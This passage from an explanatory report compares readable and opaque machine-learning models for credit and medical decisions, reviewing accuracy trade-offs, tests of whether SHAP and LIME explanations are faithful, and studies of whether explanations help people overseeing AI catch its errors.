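Lenders often apply these constraints to gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular libraries for building them. When a tree splits applicants by missed payments, the algorithm rejects any split that would give the group with more missed payments a lower predicted risk. It also limits the values further down the tree so that later splits can't reverse the order.

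Someone has to choose the direction of the monotonicity constraint for each input. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, chose directions using economic reasoning and earlier research, checked them against the training data, and left an input unconstrained if the evidence was mixed.

The result is still an opaque model, but with a few guaranteed properties. A constraint would have prevented the asthma error only if somebody had thought to include it, but an additive model can reveal errors that nobody expected.

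### What does readability cost in accuracy?

The best reason to use an opaque model is that it may make fewer mistakes. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but provides no explanation, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain each diagnosis. They expect most people to hesitate to use the tool. But at those error rates, choosing the doctor would mean 130 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument from medicine, where doctors have long prescribed drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. He concluded that reliable evidence of accuracy should matter more than an explanation.

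The comparison with drugs is fair, but regulators usually require randomised trials before approving a drug. The developers of a credit model normally have only records of past decisions, and records like these caused errors in the models in the pneumonia project.

The size of the accuracy gap therefore matters. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053, and rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess. The last column below gives each model's chance of beating the EBM on a dataset, calculated from these scores.

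| Model | Readable? | Elo score | How much lower the best model's error was, on average | Chance of beating the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | No | 1569 | 6.4% | 83% |
| LightGBM | No | 1532 | 8.3% | 80% |
| XGBoost | No | 1446 | 9.1% | 71% |
| EBM | Yes | 1292 | 14.4% | – |
| Random forest | No | 1201 | 14.9% | 37% |
| Linear model | Yes | 919 | 30.6% | 10% |

These scores contradict a common claim, repeated in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), that the EBM is about as accurate as XGBoost. The EBM still beat the random forest and was far ahead of the linear model. Each score is for a combination of several tuned models of the same type, which makes even an EBM harder to read. Without this combination, the tuned EBM scored 1236.

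The differences are often small in absolute terms. For yes-or-no predictions, Erickson and colleagues measured error as 1 minus AUC. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.80 on a dataset that matched the averages in the table, LightGBM would have about 0.81 and the best model about 0.83.

Newer readable models may narrow the gap. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features easier to interpret. The network matched XGBoost on two of six datasets and was slightly worse on the other four. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025), a network of readable logical rules ranked third on 15 datasets, and XGBoost ranked first.

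Lenders may lose less accuracy by choosing readable models than these general results suggest. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) found that readable ten-input models, including an EBM, performed about as well as XGBoost on data from Lending Club, a US online lender. One likely reason is that many people default because of events after they apply, such as losing a job, that no model has data on.

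Koklev measured how much predictive performance models lose under monotonic constraints on five public datasets. The figures below are averages across three boosting libraries. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so it reflects whether events with a predicted risk of 20% happen 20% of the time.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Relative loss in AUC | Worsening of Brier score |
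|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. On the Polish data, they made the predicted probabilities much less accurate, so a lender that looked only at AUC would have missed most of the damage. This would matter to a bank that uses those probabilities to set interest rates or reserves. The German figures are very uncertain because the test set had only 300 cases.

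Models with similar overall accuracy can also rate individual borrowers differently. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2025) compared XGBoost with and without monotonic constraints on Lending Club data. The constraints moved individual estimates towards the average but left the most important inputs much the same. Two of the researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, report in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* that accuracy differed only in the second decimal place. Some borrowers whom the original model had rated as low-risk, often younger people with higher incomes, received higher estimates from the constrained model. Predicted risk fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, which Alonso-Robisco and colleagues think explains the loss of accuracy.

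They conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. That probably depends on the lender's cut-off. Suppose the average risk is 10% and the constraints move every estimate a fifth of the way towards it. An applicant at 22% moves to 19.6% and gets a loan from a lender with a 20% cut-off. But at a lender that accepts only risks below 5%, an applicant at 4% moves to 5.2% and is refused. A lender should therefore count how many decisions change, and for whom, before adopting the constraints.

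### Images and text

All these figures are for tabular data, where each column means something to people. A curve for each pixel of an image would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but argues that developers can still build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

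One way to do this is a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced under that name in 2020. It works in two steps:

image → named concepts → prediction

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. For a knee X-ray, the first step might estimate how narrow the joint space is and whether there are bone spurs. The second step uses only these estimates to grade the arthritis. If a doctor sees that the model has wrongly reported a bone spur, they can correct that estimate and the model recalculates the grade. In Koh and colleagues' tests, concept bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks at grading arthritis, but somewhat less accurate at identifying bird species.

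In a concept bottleneck model, people can follow only the second step, which turns the estimated concepts into a prediction. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine. A concept bottleneck model could make the same mistake when it estimates a concept, and a doctor would see only that lung collapse was likely. The estimates can also carry hidden information. If the developers train both steps together, a bone-spur score of 0.63 rather than 0.61 may encode something about the image that has nothing to do with bone spurs. These models also require people to label the concepts in many training images, and they can't use an important feature that nobody named.

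A readable model for text could add up a weight for each word, but it would ignore word order and struggle to tell "I have never missed a payment" from "I have missed a payment". Organisations can often separate reading from deciding instead. The fictional lender could use a language model to extract the monthly salary from a payslip and then give that figure to an additive credit model. The extraction would remain opaque, but a person could check the salary against the payslip in seconds. (Some developers are also trying to build language models that people can read.)

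### Comparing an opaque model with a readable challenger

Rudin proposes that nobody be allowed to deploy an opaque model for high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version of this rule would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest something similar for banks, but are more willing to accept opaque models. Developers would have to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on challenger models (rival models for the same task) in scenarios with substantially different inputs.

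Suppose the fictional lender has an opaque model and wants to compare it with an EBM. It takes 10,000 past loans that neither model saw in training, uses each model to select the 8,000 it rates safest, and counts the defaults in each selection. It then repeats the test on 10,000 loans from a recession. The lender makes about 8,000 loans a year, and each default costs £4,000 on average. The opaque model would cost an extra £60,000 a year in validation, monitoring and explanation software.

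| | EBM | Opaque model | Effect of choosing the opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults, ordinary year | 480 | 456 | 24 fewer |
| Loan losses, ordinary year | £1,920,000 | £1,824,000 | £96,000 saved |
| After the extra £60,000 | £1,920,000 | £1,884,000 | £36,000 saved |
| Defaults, recession year | 800 | 816 | 16 more |
| Loan losses, recession year | £3,200,000 | £3,264,000 | £64,000 lost |
| After the extra £60,000 | £3,200,000 | £3,324,000 | £124,000 lost |

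The £36,000 saving is also uncertain. Suppose the two models choose 7,400 of the same loans and 600 different ones each, and 84 of the EBM's 600 defaulted, compared with 60 of the opaque model's. With numbers this small, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 46 defaults. After the extra costs, switching to the opaque model could leave the lender anywhere from £52,000 worse off to £124,000 better off in an ordinary year, so it should keep the EBM.

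A bank with ten times as many loans could reach a different answer with the same two models. If its extra costs were still £60,000, it would save about £900,000 in an ordinary year, and the whole confidence interval would be above zero. It would still need to address the recession result, perhaps by switching to the EBM when conditions worsen. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers that stop a model in extreme conditions, and want banks to be ready to withdraw a flawed model quickly. These safeguards work best against problems that show up in the outputs. They also recommend testing whether outputs stay stable, but this would not have exposed the asthma rule, because a model can make the same mistake consistently.

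Koklev's study is a good example of a fair comparison because the constrained and unconstrained models had the same data and the same choice of up to 625 combinations of settings. The lender should also let its developers read the EBM, correct any data errors they find and retrain both models before the final test. It should decide beforehand how large a saving would justify the opaque model, because a team that has spent a year building one will be tempted to accept almost any saving as enough.

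The lender has no repayment records for people it refused, so the test can't show which model would wrongly refuse more of them. The lender could learn something about this by approving a small random sample of applicants just above the cut-off and seeing how many repay.

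## How can a reviewer tell whether an explanation is faithful?

No later event will confirm a SHAP explanation that attributes most of a loan refusal to missed payments, whereas a lender can eventually check its model's predictions against whether borrowers repay. An opaque model also doesn't contain a list of true reasons for a reviewer to look up. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues count this among the main limitations of explanation methods, and add that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

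The fictional lender's quarterly check doesn't solve this problem. A validator who recomputes the reasons in 200 letters may find a software error or an outdated model version, but if the explanation method has low fidelity, the validator will get the same wrong reasons. Reviewers therefore use indirect tests, which check for things that should be true if the explanation is faithful, although an unfaithful explanation can pass any single test.

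### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, removing the top ones should change the prediction more than removing others would. The reviewer calculates:

drop = f(x) − f(x without its top k inputs)

Here f is the model, x is the application and k is the number of inputs to remove. The reviewer replaces the removed inputs with other applicants' values, as SHAP does.

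The refused applicant had a predicted risk of 30%, and SHAP ranked missed payments first, debt ratio second and income last. The predictions from that calculation also supply the results of a removal test:

| Order of removal | Risk with one input removed | Risk with two removed |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP's order (missed payments, then debt ratio) | 17% | 12% |
| Average over all possible orders | 22% | 16% |
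| Reverse order (income, then debt ratio) | 27% | 20% |

Removing missed payments lowers the prediction by 13 points, compared with an average of 8 points for an input chosen at random. No other single removal brings the prediction below the 20% cut-off, so the explanation passes.

This wasn't a hard test, though, because SHAP had calculated its attributions from the same predictions. The result mostly confirms that the software's arithmetic was correct. A more informative test would be to fill the gaps another way, perhaps with values from applicants who only just passed, and see whether missed payments still come first.

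A good explanation can also fail a removal test. If missed payments are in the data twice and the reviewer removes one copy, the other still supplies the information and the prediction may stay at 30%. The reviewer has to remove overlapping inputs together. Filling in the removed values can create impossible applications, as it can in SHAP, and the model's predictions for these may not mean much.

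To avoid this, Sara Hooker and colleagues designed a test called Remove and Retrain, in which the reviewer trains a new model without the removed inputs and measures how much accuracy it loses. However, the new model may find the same information in other inputs, so a small loss doesn't prove that the original model ignored the removed ones. A lender that buys its scores from another company couldn't run this test, and Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use post hoc explanations on models they have no access to.

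### Comparing the model with a simpler stand-in

LIME's explanation is a simple model fitted to the opaque one, so a reviewer can measure how well the two match. SHAP's attributions also work as a simple model if the reviewer adds up the ones for the known inputs. A common measure of fit is:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between model and stand-in) ÷ (sum of squared differences between model and its own average)

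A perfect match scores 1. For the refused applicant, the stand-in starts at 10 and adds 6.67 for debt ratio (D), 11.17 for missed payments (M) and 2.17 for income (I):

| Known inputs | none | D | M | I | D, M | D, I | M, I | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predicted risk | 10 | 16 | 20 | 12 | 27 | 17 | 22 | 30 |
| Stand-in's predicted risk | 10 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 12.2 | 27.8 | 18.8 | 23.3 | 30 |

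The fit is high, at 0.98, but the model and the stand-in would still make different decisions when only missed payments are known. The model's 20% doesn't exceed the cut-off, while the stand-in's 21.2% does. A reviewer should therefore measure the fit near the cut-off separately, because small errors there change decisions.

A stand-in model can also match the original model's predictions while relying on different inputs. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed. If someone had used the linear model to explain the random forest, the 94% match would have been little evidence that the two relied on the same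 inputs.

### Small changes and randomised weights

Two nearly identical applications with nearly identical predictions should get similar explanations. One way to measure this is to make many small changes to an application and record the worst result:

instability = largest value of (change in explanation ÷ change in inputs)

Suppose the applicant's income rises by £100 and the prediction stays at 30%, but the explanation now gives debt ratio instead of missed payments as the main reason. The reviewer would have good grounds to distrust both explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite 2018 work by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, who found that methods like LIME, which repeatedly alter the inputs and rerun the model, are more prone to such shifts than methods that use the model's gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes in the inputs).

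The reviewer should also run the explanation method twice on the same application without changing anything. Practical versions of SHAP and LIME use random samples, so the reasons can change between runs if the samples are too small.

An explanation can be stable but useless. A tool that attributed every refusal to missed payments, for example, would be perfectly stable. But some models' predictions change sharply after a small change in input. If a decision tree treats three missed payments very differently from two, a faithful explanation should also change sharply between them. The reviewer therefore has to look at the change in the prediction alongside the change in the explanation.

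As well as checking that small changes to an application leave the explanation the same when they should, a reviewer can check that the explanation changes when the model is randomised. For a neural network, the reviewer replaces the weights, which are the numbers it learns during training, with random numbers. The reviewer then explains the same cases again and calculates the rank correlation between the old and new attributions, which is 1 if the order is identical and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the correlation is high, the explanation can't depend much on what the model learned. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018, some popular methods for image models highlighted much the same parts of a picture before and after the weights were randomised.

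Boosted trees don't have weights like these, but the reviewer can shuffle the repayment outcomes among past borrowers and retrain the model. Bordt and colleagues ran a similar test on breast cancer data. They trained one classifier on the real diagnoses and another of the same type on random labels. The first reached 96% accuracy, yet the SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. A sensible-looking chart of attributions is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything. SHAP may still have described both models correctly, because even a model trained on random labels has some inputs that move its output.

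### When methods disagree

Reviewers can also run several explanation methods on the same prediction and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues gave this its standard treatment in 2022. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Most of them cared about which inputs came top, in what order and in which direction. The simplest of the six measures that Krishna and colleagues built from these answers is:

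feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) ÷ k

If SHAP ranks missed payments first and debt ratio second, and LIME ranks them the other way round, feature agreement is 1 because both methods list the same two inputs. Rank agreement, which also requires each input to be in the same position, is 0.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.90) when both divided the picture into the same large patches, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

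Some of the higher scores are less impressive than they look. The COMPAS data have only seven inputs, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Two methods that each picked five inputs at random would share 71% of them on average, so a feature agreement of 0.75 on this dataset would be close to chance.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

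The two methods can both be right even when they disagree. LIME estimates how the prediction responds to small changes to this application, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people. For example, if the model's response levels off at high debt, SHAP could give a heavily indebted applicant's debt a large weight while LIME gives it almost none. Before choosing a method, the lender should therefore decide whether its letters need to explain the effect of small changes or the effect of the applicant's differences from other people.

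Agreement isn't strong evidence either, because methods often share assumptions. Two versions of SHAP that fill in missing values the same way will make the same mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way for developers to control how much explanation methods disagree through the model's training. That could spare users some confusion, but a reviewer could no longer treat agreement between those methods as independent support. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend using a suite of methods for complex models, which is sensible as long as the reviewer investigates disagreements instead of accepting the majority result.

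### A test on real credit models

The most useful evidence for lenders comes from FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) used several models built from US credit records covering 2009 to 2017. The researchers took 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. They then ran nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, each of which listed four inputs as the drivers of each refusal.

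Since nobody knew the correct answers, Blattner and colleagues compared the tools with each other and with inputs chosen at random. They used two tests of fidelity:

- **Matching applicants.** They looked for other applicants with similar values for the four named inputs. If these really drove the refusal, the model should refuse most of the matching applicants too.
- **Changed inputs.** They changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

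| Model and source of the four inputs | Matching applicants accepted | Change in predicted risk | Refused applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models, random choice | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
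| Logistic regression, random choice | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

The SHAP rows cover the four tools that chose the inputs with the largest positive attributions, meaning those that most raised the predicted risk. On complex models, these tools were clearly better than chance, while LIME was barely better. Blattner and colleagues also repeated the second test, replacing each named input with the one most closely correlated with it. The four SHAP tools always beat these substitutes, but the LIME tools did so only 56% of the time.

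Part of the difference may come from how the tools rank inputs. Two other SHAP tools ranked them by the size of their attributions and ignored the direction, so they could list something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. For one of these tools, the model accepted 24% of the matching applicants. Two of the three LIME tools did the same, which probably explains some of LIME's poor results. A lender could therefore choose a good explanation method and still send applicants the wrong reasons because of how its software ranks inputs.

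The two tests also give different results for the logistic regression. SHAP did better on the test with matching applicants, but changing the inputs LIME named lowered the predicted risk by more. People who match on four inputs usually resemble each other in related ways too, so a tool can do well on the first test by naming something correlated with the real driver. The second test changes only the named inputs. If a lender writes "these inputs raised your predicted risk" in a refusal letter, the explanation needs to pass the second test, and a lender that reported only the first would be using the easier standard.

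Even with the best tool, changing the four inputs it identified reversed only 15% of the complex models' refusals. These models used hundreds of inputs, and many applicants were far above the cut-off. The letters could be faithful about the inputs they listed and still leave out most of what the model used.

Good tools also didn't always give the same reasons. On complex models, pairs of the four SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. Blattner and colleagues found that much of the disagreement among the better tools disappeared when they grouped similar inputs, such as different measures of late payment. With 14 broad categories, pairs of SHAP tools shared an average of 2.3 reasons. But LIME's average also rose, to 1.5, and broader categories make it easier for tools to match by chance.

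Blattner and colleagues say they can show that the four inputs a tool names do better than random or correlated inputs, but not that those four are the most important.

### Data with known drivers

One way to check an explanation method is to test it on artificial data, where the true effect of each input is known. In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, Alonso and Carbó (2022) created loan datasets in which they set how strongly each input affected default. They trained XGBoost and neural networks on these datasets, then checked whether SHAP and permutation importance ranked the inputs correctly and got their relative importance right. A version appeared in *Computational Economics* in 2025.

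Permutation importance is a global method. It shuffles one input among all applicants, so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures the damage:

importance = error after shuffling − original error

Alonso and Carbó defined error as 1 − AUC and averaged the results of ten shuffles for each input. If shuffling missed payments lowered the AUC from 0.80 to 0.74, that input's importance would be 0.06. This number doesn't show whether more missed payments raise or lower the risk.

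SHAP was generally more accurate than permutation importance, especially with XGBoost. But the accuracy of both methods varied considerably with the dataset and the model, so a lender can't assume that SHAP will be accurate for its own model. The artificial inputs also had little correlation with each other. Real credit records contain many correlated inputs, which both methods handle badly, so both would probably be less accurate on the lender's data than they were in the study.

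Alonso and Carbó's answer key was based on what caused default in their data, which may differ from what the model used. If a model failed to learn that income mattered, a faithful explanation would give income a low score and would be scored as wrong. For this reason, they trained their models carefully and examined how predictive performance affected the results.

A reviewer who wants to test only fidelity can use a known model instead of known data. The lender already has an additive challenger, and its true attributions are easy to calculate:

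attribution of an input = its term for this applicant − its average term in the comparison group

In the additive model, missed payments contributed +0.80 to the refused applicant's log-odds. If the average contribution in the comparison group is −0.10, the correct SHAP value is 0.90. Software that returns 0.60 has a bug, or is using too few samples or the wrong comparison group. A result of 0.90 shows that the software works on an additive model, but not that it will be accurate for the opaque model, which has interactions.

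Simple artificial cases can also make a method look better than it is. In Yu and colleagues' 2026 experiments with invented facts, TRAK did well when the model learned each fact from one document but badly when it learned each fact from many.

Planted answers also can't show how much explanations depend on a particular training run. Caraker and colleagues found in 2026 that rankings of inputs often change with retraining, so the lender should repeat its tests whenever it retrains the model.

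### Explainers with opposed interests

So far, the reviewer has been looking for honest mistakes. Bordt and colleagues argue that fidelity tests can't fix the problems with post hoc explanations when the organisation giving an explanation and the person receiving it want different things. Developers debugging their own model want to know how it works, but a bank that has refused a loan to someone who suspects discrimination has reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

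Bordt and colleagues' argument depends on the lack of a single true explanation. A bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the model itself, and different reasonable choices can produce different reasons. On a public German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. When they switched from boosted trees to logistic regression, fewer than half of one typical applicant's counterfactuals still worked. A bank could therefore pick the explanation that suits it without saying anything false. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

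An outside examiner can check the explanations only if they can run the model on chosen cases. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do this should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example for discrimination. They conclude that anyone unwilling to give companies this much discretion would have to prohibit opaque models for such decisions.

This argument is convincing for examiners but less so for applicants, who can't run the model. Even if an examiner finds that the model treats men and women equally, an applicant still doesn't know why it refused them or whether an incorrect record was responsible. The applicant can be given an explanation, and an authority with access to the model can check whether it is true. The CJEU's judgment in CK's case allows for a similar arrangement when a company claims trade secrecy.

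A lender also has less discretion if it fixes the explanation method, settings and comparison group before it sees any refusals, because it can't then choose a convenient explanation for each applicant. Unless a regulator prescribes these choices, the lender can still make them in a way that suits it overall.

Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to models designed to be interpretable, though they knew of no research that had tested such models where interests conflict. The simple scorecard used earlier to illustrate the US rules gives some reason to doubt this. It was completely readable, yet its main reason for refusal changed from payment history to debt when the comparison group changed. People can see what a readable model calculates, but someone still has to decide which parts of the calculation to call the reasons.

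The FinRegLab results partly rebut the claim that explanations are too ambiguous to check, since the tests separated good tools from nearly random ones. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable methods, but object that tests can't choose between the reasonable ones that remain. They seem to be right about this, since the best SHAP tools in the FinRegLab study usually shared fewer than half of their reasons.

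### What a pass is worth

The evidence that the lender's explanations are faithful is much stronger if they pass every test than if they pass only one. Passing them all would mean that removing the named inputs lowers the predicted risk more than removing random or closely correlated ones, that the stand-in fits well near the cut-off, and that small changes to the inputs change the explanations only slightly. The attributions would also change when the lender shuffles the outcomes and retrains, and they would be correct for the additive model. A tool that always named missed payments would pass the stability test but fail a test in which another input was responsible.

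The lender could then reasonably say that its method, with these settings and this version of the model, usually identifies inputs that actually raised the applicant's predicted risk. That supports a letter saying "these were among the main reasons", but not one saying "these were the only reasons" or promising that improving those inputs would secure a loan.

Whoever sets the pass mark also has to put a number on "usually" by deciding what failure rate is acceptable. If the lender tests a random sample of 200 refusals and all of them pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a lender that refuses 10,000 people a year would give about 150 of them bad explanations. A random sample may also contain very few people from a small group, such as applicants with no credit history, so the lender should test such groups separately.

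An explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would have shown that it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and a reviewer who rejected that explanation as implausible would have mistaken the model's error for an error in the explanation. Even when both the model and the explanation are sound, the loan officer may misread the explanation or ignore it.

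## Do explanations help the people who oversee AI?

A loan officer who reads a faithful explanation might understand the model better, trust it more, catch more of its mistakes or make better decisions. Discussions of explainability often treat these as one benefit, but researchers measure them separately. The fictional lender could measure them like this:

| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Understanding the model | Officers predict what risk the model will give a new applicant |
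| Trusting the model | Officers rate how confident they are in it |
| Catching its errors | The share of wrong recommendations that officers reject |
| Deciding better | The accuracy of officers using the model, compared with officers alone and the model alone |

An explanation can increase trust in a model and still make oversight worse. If it makes an officer trust the model more and check it less, more bad recommendations will get through. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that someone can also trust an AI more after seeing an explanation without understanding how the AI works.

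### Transparent models and missed errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people do better with an interpretable model (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices, most with a model's help. The model used either two inputs or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

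People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input version did, even though following the model would have made them more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when another 750 people did the task with lower prices.

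Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, with 800 people, telling people that the apartment was unusual improved their estimates and almost eliminated the difference. The participants were lay people using one simple model, so professionals might behave differently.

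### When the person and the AI are equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to help people, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people and would have done better alone than the two did together. In one study on spotting fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people using the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

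They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. For the beer reviews, the results were:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People shown the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
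| People also shown the words that supported the answer | 88% |

People and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but the explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot. Expert-written explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy either, though more people rated the AI's help as useful when it came with them.

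### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Every participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

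The clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary model and its explanations than without AI. With a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't reverse the drop. Yet the explanations had exposed the model's fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

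This result is the most worrying of the three for an organisation that relies on human oversight, because the clinicians were qualified and had evidence in front of them that the model was wrong.

### Newer studies, including language models

The older experiments could be unrepresentative, so pooled results are useful. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI means explainable AI), combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. The effects below are differences in average performance, divided by how much individuals vary.

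| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations, against AI without them | 0.09 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

An effect of 0.52 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 70th, and an effect of 0.09 to about the 54th. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer. Explanations appear most helpful in the weakest studies. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between types of explanation weren't significant.

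A person using AI also tends to do worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) estimated this loss as an effect size of 0.23, based on over 100 experiments. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), explanations did not account for which combinations did better.

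The same three researchers covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), for which AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. Those experiments may also have differed in their tasks or in how good the AI was, so Haag's comparison of AI with and without explanations is better evidence of what the explanation itself adds.

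*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with either no AI or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it wrote before its answer, were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

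But GPT-4 was itself right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

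The figures on wrong advice give little support for their suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses that came with reasoning and 30.6% of those in the standard format. Only four or five of the 20 diagnoses were wrong in these formats, so neither figure is precise.

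Other medical results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and explanations, but the last increase wasn't significant. Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, made no difference in six and worsened performance in two.

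Overall, the newer evidence confirms that explanations usually add little to accuracy once people have the AI's answer. They may still help in some cases, and the variation between studies suggests that their effect depends heavily on the task.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people develop a general rule about when to follow the AI and rarely analyse each recommendation. An officer who has seen 50 sensible recommendations may not read the reasons for the next one.

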